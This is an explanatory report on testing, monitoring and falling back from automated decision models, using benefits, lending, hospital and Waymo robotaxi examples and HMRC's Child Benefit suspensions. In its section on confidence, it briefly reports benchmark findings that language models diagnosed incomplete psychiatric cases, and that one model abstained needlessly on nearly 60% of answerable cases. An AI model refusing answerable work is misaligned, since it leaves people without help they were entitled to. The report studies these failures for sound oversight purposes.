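When an agency compares a model's error rates across many groups, one group will usually look bad by chance. If the true error rate is 5% in each of ten groups and the agency checks 100 claims from each, the worst group will typically show a rate of 8% or 9%. The agency should test that group again with new claims before concluding that the model treats it unfairly.

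### Writing a requirement

A usable requirement for the imaginary agency could have four parts. The numbers here are only examples.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Declared range of valid use | New claims on the 2026 form from people of working age, with payroll records no more than 35 days old |
| Worst-group error | No more than 5% of scores wrong overall, and no more than 8% in any group on an agreed list |
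| Stability under harmless changes | No more than 1% of scores change category when testers alter the wording, spelling or order but not the facts |
| Performance with damaged data | No more than 10% of scores wrong when payroll records are missing |

The declared range serves the same purpose as a car's operational design domain and needs the same kind of monitoring. The agency can easily check the date on a payroll record, but it will find it harder to notice that this month's claimants differ from those in the training data.

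The agency has to decide who bears the risk when a test of the error limits is inconclusive. Suppose testers find 5 wrong scores among 100 claims from one group. The observed rate of 5% is below the 8% limit, but the agency can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 10%. With 25 wrong scores among 500 claims, the observed rate is the same, but the upper bound falls to about 7%. Requiring the upper bound to be below 8% makes the agency responsible for collecting enough evidence. When a group is too small for that, caseworkers can decide its claims without the model.

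The 2026 regulation makes testing by group easier by letting providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data is not enough. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

Some language models give different answers to identical text, so the testers should begin the stability test by submitting unchanged claims twice and counting how many scores differ, as a baseline. They should also make some changes that ought to matter, such as adding a second income, and check that the score moves in the right direction. Otherwise a model that gives every claim the same score would pass.

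If none of the scores change, 299 altered claims are enough to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such alterations would change a score. A test of this size is practical, especially because software can produce many of the alterations and a caseworker only has to confirm that the facts are the same.

These tests can't cover everything on the list of disturbances. It is difficult to simulate how thousands of claimants will adapt to a model they haven't encountered yet, and attackers will try things the testers did not think of. A requirement should therefore also state when the agency must repeat the tests, for example after a new model version, a new form, a change in the law or a change in a supplier's data.

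### When robustness costs accuracy

One objection to strict robustness requirements is that they can make a model worse under ordinary conditions, which are the most common. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt found some support for this in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which tested models on 15 tasks using tables of data from areas such as health, finance and public policy. Methods designed for robustness could narrow the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar data, but they lowered accuracy on the familiar data. Models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on unfamiliar data, so improving ordinary accuracy was often a good way to prepare for a shift.

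Nolte and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is unavoidable, but it can matter in practice. Suppose the agency has to choose between two models. Model A relies heavily on payroll data and is wrong on 5% of claims when the data are good and 30% when the feed is broken. Model B relies less on payroll data and is wrong on 7% and 12%, respectively.

If the feed is broken on 5 of the year's 250 working days, model A produces 4,900 wrong scores on the good days and 600 on the bad ones, a total of 5,500. Model B produces 6,860 and 240, a total of 7,100. Choosing model B, the more robust model, would add 1,600 wrong scores a year. Model B produces fewer wrong scores overall only if the feed is broken on more than 10% of working days.

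The totals don't show how the mistakes cluster. On a bad day, model A gets 120 of the 400 claims wrong, compared with 48 for model B. But model B makes 1,600 more mistakes overall, which is a lot to accept in order to avoid five bad days.

The agency could avoid most of this trade-off by using model A normally and switching to model B whenever the feed breaks. That would result in 4,900 mistakes on days when the feed works and 240 on days when it is broken. The total of 5,140 is fewer than with either model alone. Jensen and colleagues call a system responsive if it adapts its behaviour to the conditions, as a car does when it slows down in snow. The agency would have to maintain two models, and it would get the full benefit only if it noticed the broken feed on the first day.

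## Detecting faults when the right answer comes late or never

A backup model for days when a data feed breaks helps only if the agency notices the break. A wrong refusal is harder to notice than a crash because it looks much like a correct one, and unless the claimant appeals, the agency may never receive evidence of the mistake.

### Late and selective outcomes

If a typical default comes two years after the loan, a lender that makes 1,000 loans a month will make about 24,000 before it can properly judge the first month's decisions. It can watch for missed payments in the first three months instead, but the people who miss an early payment may not be the ones who eventually default. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, describes checks of measured accuracy as better suited to periodic audits than to real-time alarms because of such delays.

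Other outcomes are selective, meaning the decision determines whether anyone observes them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether they would return. A lender likewise never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

In this invented example, a lender accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants and can observe only the first row.

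| | Repaid, or would have | Defaulted, or would have | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 accepted | 665 | 35 | 95% |
| 300 rejected | 120 | 180 | 60% |
| All 1,000 | 785 | 215 | 84.5% |

The lender measures an accuracy of 95%, although 120 of the people it turned away would have repaid. It would still measure 95% if that number were 250.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. If an AI system would have rejected someone whom a loan officer had accepted, the repayment record showed which decision was right. If the system would have accepted someone the officer had rejected, there was no repayment record because no loan had been made. D'Amour points out that a bad loan mainly costs the lender, while a wrong rejection mainly hurts the applicant.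 The lender therefore has more evidence about the mistakes that cost it money, and more reason to correct them.

The hidden errors can be large. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues simulated a lender, so they knew which applicants would have repaid, even those the lender rejected. Tests on accepted applicants alone suggested that about 1.4% of the loans the lender's model approved would go bad, but the true figure was about 21%.

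Eligibility for a benefit is usually easier to establish. HMRC's refusal to pay a parent doesn't change whether she lives in the UK. The agency lacks the right answer only because nobody has checked, and a second caseworker can often find it by investigating the refusal.

### Checks on incoming data

Checks on the integrity of incoming data don't require known outcomes, and they can stop a bad batch before it affects anyone. Before scoring each day's 400 claims, the imaginary agency's software could confirm that every age is between 0 and 120, that payroll records are no more than 35 days old, and that the file has about as many rows as usual. *From Biosignals to Bedside*, a review of wearable health monitors, recommends similar checks, such as watching for failed data retrieval, alongside monitoring the model's performance and its effect on staff and patients.

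Range and recency checks can't detect a wrong value that looks normal. If a coding mistake moves every income down one row in the file, each claimant is matched with someone else's income, but every figure is still recent and within the permitted range.

Comparing even 20 of those incomes with tax records would expose the mistake, because almost none would match. But an independent source has gaps too. A parent without a job, for instance, has no payroll record, and HMRC's payroll check cleared only about 38 claimants for every 100 that HMRC eventually confirmed to be eligible.

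### Drift tests and unfamiliar cases

Drift is a distribution shift that develops while a model is in use. Drift tests compare recent inputs or scores with those from a reference period. Lenders often use the **population stability index**, which sorts values into groups and compares the size of each group in the two periods. If *e* is a group's share of cases in the reference period and *a* is its share now, then

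population stability index = sum over all groups of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* ÷ *e*)

The index is zero if no share has changed, and a common alarm threshold is 0.2. Suppose 10% of claims normally receive a high-risk score and 90% do not. If the high-risk share rises to 20%, the index is only about 0.08, so the agency could flag twice as many people as usual without triggering an alarm. The share would have to reach almost 27% to trigger one.

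With small samples, the index has the opposite problem and raises false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing had changed. The index raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100 records, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. Splitting 50 records into ten groups leaves about five in each, so chance alone changes each group's share a lot. The imaginary agency's 400 daily claims would be enough, but a local office with 50 would need to combine several days of claims.

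Singh also tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 and detected the larger shifts on up to 90% of days. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, rarely raised a false alarm but detected almost none of the real shifts.

False alarms also become more frequent as the number of tests grows. An agency that tests 20 unrelated inputs every day, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will get at least one false alarm on about 64% of days. Dividing each test's 5% rate by 20 reduces that to about 5% of days, but Singh found that stricter thresholds can also miss more real drift.

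Testing each input separately would not detect the misplaced incomes, because the file still contains the same incomes. A test on the scores might, since mismatched incomes and rents would probably produce some odd scores. Neither kind of test can directly track a characteristic that nobody records. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* warns that the characteristics that define important groups of patients often go unrecorded.

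Unfamiliar-case detection instead examines one case at a time. A common method trains a second network to compress and reconstruct typical cases. If it reconstructs a new case badly, the case is probably unlike the training data. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes a laboratory that used reconstruction error to monitor a model for detecting leukaemia cells in blood and bone marrow. Over six months in 2024, the check flagged 26 of 874 samples, or 3%. Most were isolated outliers. The laboratory treated five or more samples deviating in the same direction on one day as a sign of possible drift, but this never happened.

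At the imaginary agency, such a check could send an unusual household's claim to a caseworker, but it would be much less useful for an ordinary-looking claim with an out-of-date income figure.

### Do drift alarms predict a loss of accuracy?

A drift alarm shows that the data have changed, but the model may be as accurate as before. In *CredWise* (2026), a study of loan data, one input was the share of their available credit that borrowers were using. The stability index for this input rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018. The paper cautions that this rise alone does not show that the model got worse.

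In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Their monitor compared the model's outputs over time without using outcomes, and its alarms often coincided with losses of accuracy. For example, it detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two laboratory tests, and after those changes the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower. Retraining the model after an alarm also worked better than retraining it at fixed intervals.

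However, the monitor detected no overall shift when the researchers compared the pandemic period with earlier data. It detected one only when they used a moving 14-day window, so whether a hospital gets a warning can depend on the choice of window. The main article also gives no false-alarm rate, which a hospital would need to estimate how much staff time false alarms would waste.

A larger study gives less support to input monitoring. The US Veterans Health Administration scores about five million veterans on their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined the 10% with the highest risk scores. The share of this group who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant about 18,288 more false positives.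 Overall accuracy and AUC stayed stable, so a dashboard showing only those two figures would have missed the change.

Most of the fall happened because hospitalisations and deaths became less common among all veterans, dropping from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the model still flagged the top 10%. In both years it flagged about 48% of the veterans who went to hospital or died, so it had not become much worse at finding them. But a clinic that contacted everyone on the list would have spent more of its time on people who didn't need it.

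Tests on the inputs would probably have given little warning. The largest one-year fall, from 18.4% to 15.7%, affected scores from December 2019, but most of the input changes appeared over the following year. Retraining the model without the inputs that had changed did not reduce the loss.

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, found that even a change in measured AUC can be a misleading sign of a fault. Using data on 1.3 million loans, Xu followed models that predict which US homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so a model can badly underestimate the number of early repayments while still ranking the loans well. In simulations that kept the relationship between scores and repayments fixed, Xu reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in AUC in one period and 70% in a later one, though with wide margins of error. Most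 of the variation in AUC therefore did not require any change in that relationship.

The population stability index can't detect a change in that relationship because it does not use outcomes. Xu's method tests separately whether the number of repayments has changed and whether the scores still predict which loans are repaid. If the method's assumptions hold, the second test's main alarm has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely. But the method needs regular outcomes, which a lender does not have for rejected applicants.

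A monitor that looks free of false alarms may not have run for long enough to raise one. In *AEGIS*, a drift test raised no false alarms on 100 batches of patients from the hospital that supplied its reference data, and it detected every batch of at least 500 patients from a different hospital. Zero false alarms in 100 independent tests would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 11 a year for a daily test. The experiment also did not measure whether a model's predictions were worse for patients from a different hospital.

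The right threshold can also vary between places. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, applied one alarm setting to three patient cohorts with artificial drift. In one cohort, the monitor detected the drift in all 16 runs but raised 27 false alarms. In another, it raised no false alarms but missed the drift in 7 of 16 runs. The paper recommends choosing a threshold by weighing the harm from late detection against the effort of investigating false alarms.

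Automatic retraining is risky even when an alarm is correct. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examined 29 combinations of model, data and detector. More correct alarms correlated with higher model error in 12 of them, and with lower error in only two. These are correlations, but they are a good reason for staff to investigate an alarm before retraining the model.

Institutions mostly have to decide for themselves how to detect a loss of performance. The FDA and European authorities encourage monitoring but do not specify a method, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*.

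### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

An agency can use older cases with known answers to estimate its model's current accuracy without waiting for new outcomes. Suppose the model was right on 96% of employed people's claims and 80% of self-employed people's. If 10% of claimants were self-employed, overall accuracy was 94.4%. If 40% are self-employed now, the estimate falls to 0.6 × 96% + 0.4 × 80% = 89.6%.

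The calculation assumes that the model is still right on 80% of self-employed claims. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind similarly assume that the inputs may change but their relationship to the outcome does not. If a new law changes which self-employed people qualify, the estimate will stay at 89.6% however many decisions are wrong.

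Another method estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a well-calibrated model is on average 90% confident in 400 scores, about 360 should be right. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, warn that deep networks are often overconfident, especially when some categories are rare. Their method corrects the confidence separately for each category, and they report accurate estimates on medical images. Fraud is also rare, so a benefits agency would need a similar correction.

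When lenders see outcomes only for the applicants they accept, checking a model requires guesses about the people who were turned down. In a simulation of a lender, Kozodoi and colleagues drew each rejected applicant's missing outcome at random many times, using that applicant's estimated probability of default. This cut the typical error in the estimated share of bad loans from 20 percentage points to 9. The method was more accurate than ignoring rejected applicants even when the estimated probabilities were poor, but an error of 9 points is still large.

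*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studied neurological cases in which treatment decisions determined which patients' recovery anyone could observe. For the other patients, the researchers used specialists' judgements about what would have happened. This is better than leaving those patients out, but it will hide the model's errors if the specialists share its mistaken assumptions.

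### Random audits

The most dependable check is to thoroughly investigate a random sample of cleared claims. If a share *p* of all cleared claims is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no wrong claims is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if careful caseworkers find no errors in the 300 claims, the agency can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

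| Share of cleared claims that are wrong | Sample for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The required sample hardly depends on how many claims there are, so an agency ten times as large could use the same 300.

An audit would have quickly exposed the problem with the imaginary agency's selection model, which left 8,000 incorrect claims among the 90,000 that nobody opened. A random sample of 300 unopened claims would contain about 27 errors, enough to estimate the total at between 5,000 and 11,000. The audit would correct only those errors, but caseworkers could look for common causes among them.

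Spread over a year, 300 audits come to 1.2 per working day. If a broken feed makes 30% of cleared claims wrong, auditors will find the first error after about three working days on average. If a fault makes only 1% wrong, finding the first error will take about four months. That delay may be acceptable when the error is a small overpayment, but it would be far too long for a fault in a self-driving car.

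Agencies should also audit refusals, as the US does for its food-aid programme, SNAP, by reviewing cases in which states denied, ended or suspended a household's benefits. In the 2023 fiscal year, 17% of these decisions were inaccurate, and 44.5% of cases had some error, including late or unclear notices, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. The following year, the share of cases with some error was 43.8%, ranging from 7.1% in South Dakota to 82.3% in Georgia, according to the agency's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025).

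SNAP's better-known payment error rate covers only households that received benefits, so it excludes families wrongly refused food aid. USDA (2026) announced a rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year.

Auditing rejected loans is harder, because investigation can't show whether someone would have repaid a loan they never received. To find out, the lender has to make some loans at random. Monedo, the company that supplied Kozodoi and colleagues with real data, did this with 1,967 applications in Spain. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of those it had accepted normally. The lender's screening can't explain the whole gap. Even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the rate for accepted and rejected applicants together would have been only about 58%, so the random group must have differed in some other way, perhaps because they applied at a different time.

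Random audits cost money and trouble people who did nothing wrong. If 1% of cleared claims are wrong, about 297 of the 300 audits will find nothing. But at an hour each, the audits take 300 hours a year, compared with the 20,000 hours that ten caseworkers spend on claims. The selection model already sends staff to 8,000 correct claims a year, so 300 more is a small addition, and worth making to find out what the model misses. Caseworkers can do many of the audits from existing records, keep paying the claimant in the meantime, and explain in any letter that the selection was random. Some audits will also help the claimant by revealing an underpayment.

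The objection is much stronger when the check can do harm. About 1,300 of Monedo's random loans went bad, which hurt borrowers as well as the company. A hospital can't perform biopsies on healthy-looking patients to audit a model, and a court can't release defendants at random. These institutions have to rely on weaker evidence, such as comparisons of lenient and strict judges, which researchers used in New York.

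### Complaints, appeals and staff reports

HMRC learned of its travel-data problem from telephone calls and members of Parliament, not from a drift test. Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to monitor, and they cost the agency little to collect. If the agency normally receives ten complaints a week about refusals and they arrive independently, a week with 20 or more should occur by chance only about once in five or six years. Staff should therefore investigate such a rise immediately, even if each complaint looks minor.

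But the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many people a fault has harmed. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 500 claimants who speak the official language well and 500 who do not. If 20% of the first group and 2% of the second complain, the agency receives 100 complaints from the first group and 10 from the second. It may conclude that the fault mostly affects the first group and fix it only for them. People who are ill, afraid of officials or unaware that they can appeal are also easy to miss, and they may need the money most.

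Complaints rarely reveal overpayments or the cases that a selection model passes over. Successful appeals are stronger evidence because someone has examined the case, but they may arrive months later.

Staff can report problems without waiting for the right answer. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* urges clinicians to report cases in which their judgement differs from an AI system's prediction. An agency could add a button for this to the caseworker's screen and count the reports by office and type of claim. A fall in reports could mean that the model had improved or that caseworkers had stopped checking it. Comparing the reports with the errors found in random audits would help show which.

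## What to do when the model's output cannot be trusted

An agency that discovers a broken data feed in the morning may still have 400 claims to decide that day. It can switch the model off, but people will keep applying and their rent will still be due. A driverless car in trouble can pull over, but the closest an agency can come to that is to delay decisions, which may do as much harm as getting them wrong.

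### The safe state of a decision

Before a fault occurs, someone has to choose a default for what happens to a case while nobody can trust the model's output. The right default depends on who gets hurt by waiting and how badly.

| Decision | Default while the output is unreliable | Harm the default can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pension already in payment | Keep paying the last amount that staff checked | Some overpayments, which the agency may recover |
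| Asylum claim | Let the applicant stay, with housing and support, until an official decides | Months of uncertainty, often apart from family |
| Hospital alert for a dangerous illness | Tell staff the alert is off, and have them use a simple bedside score | More work for nurses, and some illness found later |
| Police stop based on a face match | No stop unless the officer has other grounds | A wanted person may get away |

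The pension is the easiest case because the agency can return to the earlier, correct amount. A new pension claim has no earlier amount, so the agency might pay a provisional sum. An asylum claim has no harmless answer, because a wrong refusal can send someone back to danger and a wrong grant is hard to withdraw. Waiting is the least bad default there, but only with a time limit and a rule for which claims are decided first.

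Switching off the hospital alert without telling anyone can be worse than never having installed it, because a nurse who has relied on it for a year may take a quiet screen to mean that the patient is stable. The police officer has only seconds to decide, and cannot refer the match to a colleague before the person walks away.

For payments, a rough calculation helps. Let *p* be the probability that the claimant is entitled to the money, *H* the harm of wrongly stopping it and *C* the cost of wrongly continuing it. Continuing is the better default if

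*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If 99% of pensioners are entitled to their payments, stopping all payments makes sense only if making a wrong payment does more than 99 times as much harm as wrongly stopping one.

### Chow's rule

Often only some of a model's outputs are doubtful, and the model can abstain on those cases and refer them to a person. At the imaginary agency, a referred claim gets no score, and an experienced caseworker decides it from the full file.

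C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a model should do this. Suppose a wrong output costs 1, a referral costs *d*, and the model gives its preferred answer a probability *p* of being right. Giving that answer costs 1 − *p* on average. The model should therefore refer the case when 1 − *p* is greater than *d*, or

*p* < 1 − *d*

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, a 2020 paper, gives the example of a referral cost, *d*, of 0.2, where the model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. The more likely answer to a yes-or-no question has a probability of at least 50%, so the model never refers a question if *d* is 0.5 or more.

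The penalty for referring a claim, *d*, has to include the caseworker's mistakes as well as their time. If caseworkers get 10% of referred claims wrong and their time adds 0.05, *d* is 0.15 and the threshold is 85%.

The simple rule also gives all wrong answers the same weight. Suppose the agency assigns a loss of 5 to a wrong refusal, 1 to a wrong payment and 0.2 to a referral. It should then pay if the claimant is more than 80% likely to be eligible, refuse if that probability is below 4%, and refer all other claims to a caseworker.

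All this relies on the model's probabilities being right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, a 2018 paper, points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Suppose a mistake has a cost of 1 and a referral has a cost of 0.15. If a model reports 95% confidence on 1,000 claims but is right on only 800, the rule refers none of them, and the 200 mistakes have a total cost of 200. Referring all 1,000 would have had a total cost of 150.

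### Confidence where the data are sparse

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) explains why a model's probabilities are most likely to be misleading in unusual cases. A model usually draws a boundary between two answers and is least confident about cases close to it. Distance from the boundary is a useful guide to confidence where the training data contain many similar cases. Where they contain few or none, the model's assumptions determine where the boundary runs, so distance from it means very little, and the model can be very confident about a kind of person who never appeared in the data.

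Varshney and Alemzadeh give the example of a model that predicted which IBM employees would resign. An employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion might match no one in the data. They recommend that a person always examine such rare combinations of traits, regardless of the model's confidence. An agency therefore needs to refer a case to a person if the model's confidence is low or if the case is unlike those in the data.

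Referring a decision to a person is suitable when there is enough time for someone to review it. A system that works in milliseconds needs an automatic safeguard, like a train's dead man's switch, which stops the train if the driver lets go. A benefits agency has time for referrals, but it also needs enough staff to review them.

Language models can be poor at recognising when they lack information. *Ask Before You Diagnose*, a July 2026 benchmark for psychiatry, included cases that experts considered too incomplete to diagnose. Most models diagnosed more than 60% of them, even when explicitly allowed to abstain, and Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B was more cautious, but also abstained on nearly 60% of the cases that did contain enough information. An agency that only instructs a model to abstain when unsure may get fewer bad answers but more needless referrals, so it has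 to measure both.

### Who benefits from abstention

Letting a model abstain when its confidence is low can raise its average accuracy but do little for the people it serves worst. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five image and text datasets. In one task, a model judged whether one sentence followed from another. When it answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 77% to 95% on the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% on the worst. In another task, recognising hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

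Abstaining when it is unsure can raise a model's error rate on the cases it still scores. In an invented example, a model scores 100 claims from refugees and gets 30 wrong. It is confident about 50 of the claims, including 20 that it got wrong. If it abstains on the other 50, its error rate on the claims it still scores rises from 30% to 40%. The number of wrong scores falls from 30 to 20, so refugees may still be better off if caseworkers decide the other 50 claims well. But an agency that reported only the model's overall accuracy would miss the 20 confident mistakes.

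Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate on each. Training a model this way requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and agencies often don't have that information.

Abstention also affects the person who receives the case. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients with breathing failure, which can have several causes at once. A model predicted each of three causes separately. For one group, the researchers replaced the model's wrong predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

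| On the predictions that were mostly wrong | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped clinicians from overtreating but not from missing treatments that patients needed. When the model gave no prediction about a disease, they may have assumed that the patient did not have it, although they had all confirmed that a missing prediction did not mean this. The researchers also used the right answers to choose which predictions to withhold, so a real model, without those answers, would select them less accurately.

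Jabbour and colleagues mention an earlier conservation experiment in which the AI showed either its full output or nothing, and abstention did reduce the harm from wrong outputs. The agency would probably do better to withhold a claim's whole score than to show part of it. It could also give the reason, such as a missing payroll record, so that caseworkers do not have to guess.

### When referrals outrun the staff

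Suppose the agency's model normally refers 20 of its 400 daily claims to a team that can decide 40 a day by hand. Then the payroll feed breaks, the model's confidence drops on many more claims, and referrals rise to 120 a day. The backlog grows by 80 claims a day and reaches 800 after ten working days. At 40 claims a day, a claimant referred on the tenth day waits 20 working days for a decision.

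Repairing the feed does not clear the queue. Referrals fall back to 20 a day, which leaves the team room for only 20 old claims. In general,

days to clear the backlog = days of fault × (referrals during the fault − capacity) ÷ (capacity − normal referrals)

Here that is 10 × 80 ÷ 20, or 40 working days. A two-week fault causes eight more weeks of delay.

Chow's rule assumes that every referral to a person has the same cost. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost vary from case to case, but when reviewers are busy, it also depends on how many other cases are waiting, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out. People may also make worse decisions when they are tired. The method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how a person's accuracy changes with the work they have already done, and sets upper and lower limits on their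 workload.

Raising *d* as the queue grows is sensible when the model is sound, but dangerous during a shared fault, because a higher *d* lowers the threshold for answering. The model would then decide more claims without referral just when its data are at their worst. At some point the agency has to stop referring claims one by one and apply its default to all of them.

The agency should also look for a common cause. About 100 of the 120 daily referrals come from the broken feed, and the repaired model can score those claims normally. If the agency runs the 800 waiting claims through the model again, only about 133 should still need the referral team, which can clear them in about seven working days instead of the 40 needed for all 800. Waiting for the feed to come back before deciding any claims would delay every claimant.

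A jump in referrals is also a useful sign of a fault. If referrals are independent and average 20 a day, the standard deviation is about 4.4, so a day with 40 is almost certainly not due to chance. Monitoring referrals does not catch faults that leave the model confident, such as out-of-date payroll figures.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the cars crossed dark junctions with few problems at first. By evening, they were sending remote workers so many confirmation requests that the answers came late.

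During San Francisco's December power outage, just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area. The company had about 70 remote assistants, located in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if all of them had been on duty and working only on San Francisco, each would have been responsible for more than 11 cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes, based on the company's data.

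The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. The surge in requests also slowed the hotline that the emergency services use to reach Waymo, which made it harder for the city to report the backlog. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

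Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that experts at first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* instead attributes the problem to a concentrated spike in requests for confirmation, a step the company had introduced out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

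Stopping to wait for an answer is a reasonable default for one car but not for hundreds. Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that sorting requests poorly can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. Some stopped cars were blocking others, so the order in which staff freed them mattered.

Most of the cars were sending queries about the same thing. Waymo has since arranged to notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that a car at a junction where the traffic lights are out doesn't need to send a query. It has also introduced a system for prioritizing problems. The company declined to tell the city how many cars each remote worker covers, so outsiders can't judge how large a surge in queries it could now handle.

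### The Child Benefit suspensions

In its Child Benefit scheme, HMRC chose the wrong default and applied it to thousands of people. Its data matching involved no machine learning, but HMRC would have faced the same choice of default if a model had flagged the same families.

In the 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office identified those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC investigated 4,183 of these matches. Experienced staff cleared 527 by checking payroll records, and HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants and asked them for evidence. It found that 2,245 of those 3,656 (61%) were ineligible, according to the National Audit Office.

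HMRC took the 61% as support for suspending payments first, since its other Child Benefit checks found fraud or error in only about half of cases. But the pilot had also stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reported that an internal HMRC document also justified suspension as a way to prompt people to get in touch.

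Staff chose the changes for the full rollout at a workshop in May 2025. They moved the payroll check to the end because they lacked experienced staff. They also lengthened the letter for people who had travelled to most European countries, without testing the new version, which had 14 pages and 73 questions. An internal audit later found that no senior official was responsible for the scheme and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of these changes.

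HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August 2025, and thousands a week from mid-September.

| Week beginning | New enquiries | Calls from claimants | Calls per 100 open enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | 1,438 | 132 | 4 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 1,131 | 13 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 2,156 | 13 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 2,798 | 13 |
| 27 October | 743 | 3,205 | 16 |

HMRC realised in mid-October that it had to act, but it opened more enquiries in the week beginning 20 October than in any other. It did not stop until the end of the month, and by then it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

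The rate of calls had already trebled by the week beginning 29 September. If HMRC had paused at the end of that week, about 14,000 claimants would have kept their payments while it investigated. The need to pause was harder to see at the time, because HMRC had expected more calls as the scheme grew, and the rate had briefly reached 10 in August, when there were few open enquiries.

The repair was fairly quick once it began. Within two to four weeks, HMRC had trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check, set up a dedicated telephone team and given people four more weeks to reply. It completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. It could not tell the auditors how long families had typically waited for their money.

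By 27 July 2026, HMRC had found about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible, with about 100 enquiries still open, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, Marks (2026). In Northern Ireland, where the data were weakest, 744 of 826 claimants (90%) were eligible. The National Audit Office's press release gives a lower figure of "over 8,000" eligible claimants because it leaves out the 5,327 whom the late payroll check cleared, although HMRC had suspended their payments too.

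Since the restart in March 2026, staff again check payroll records first, and HMRC by default keeps paying during the month's notice. If the claimant does not reply, HMRC suspends the payments and allows another month before ending them. HMRC can therefore still use suspension to prompt a reply, but only from people who have not answered a letter. It also cut the number of pieces of evidence it requires from four to two. At first it opened no more than 50 enquiries a week, with a separate team checking every case, and it raised the limit to 100 in late April.

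It had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650, almost half of which concerned ineligible claimants. That share may still rise, because ineligible claims took longer to settle in the first rollout.

### Does it cost too much to keep paying?

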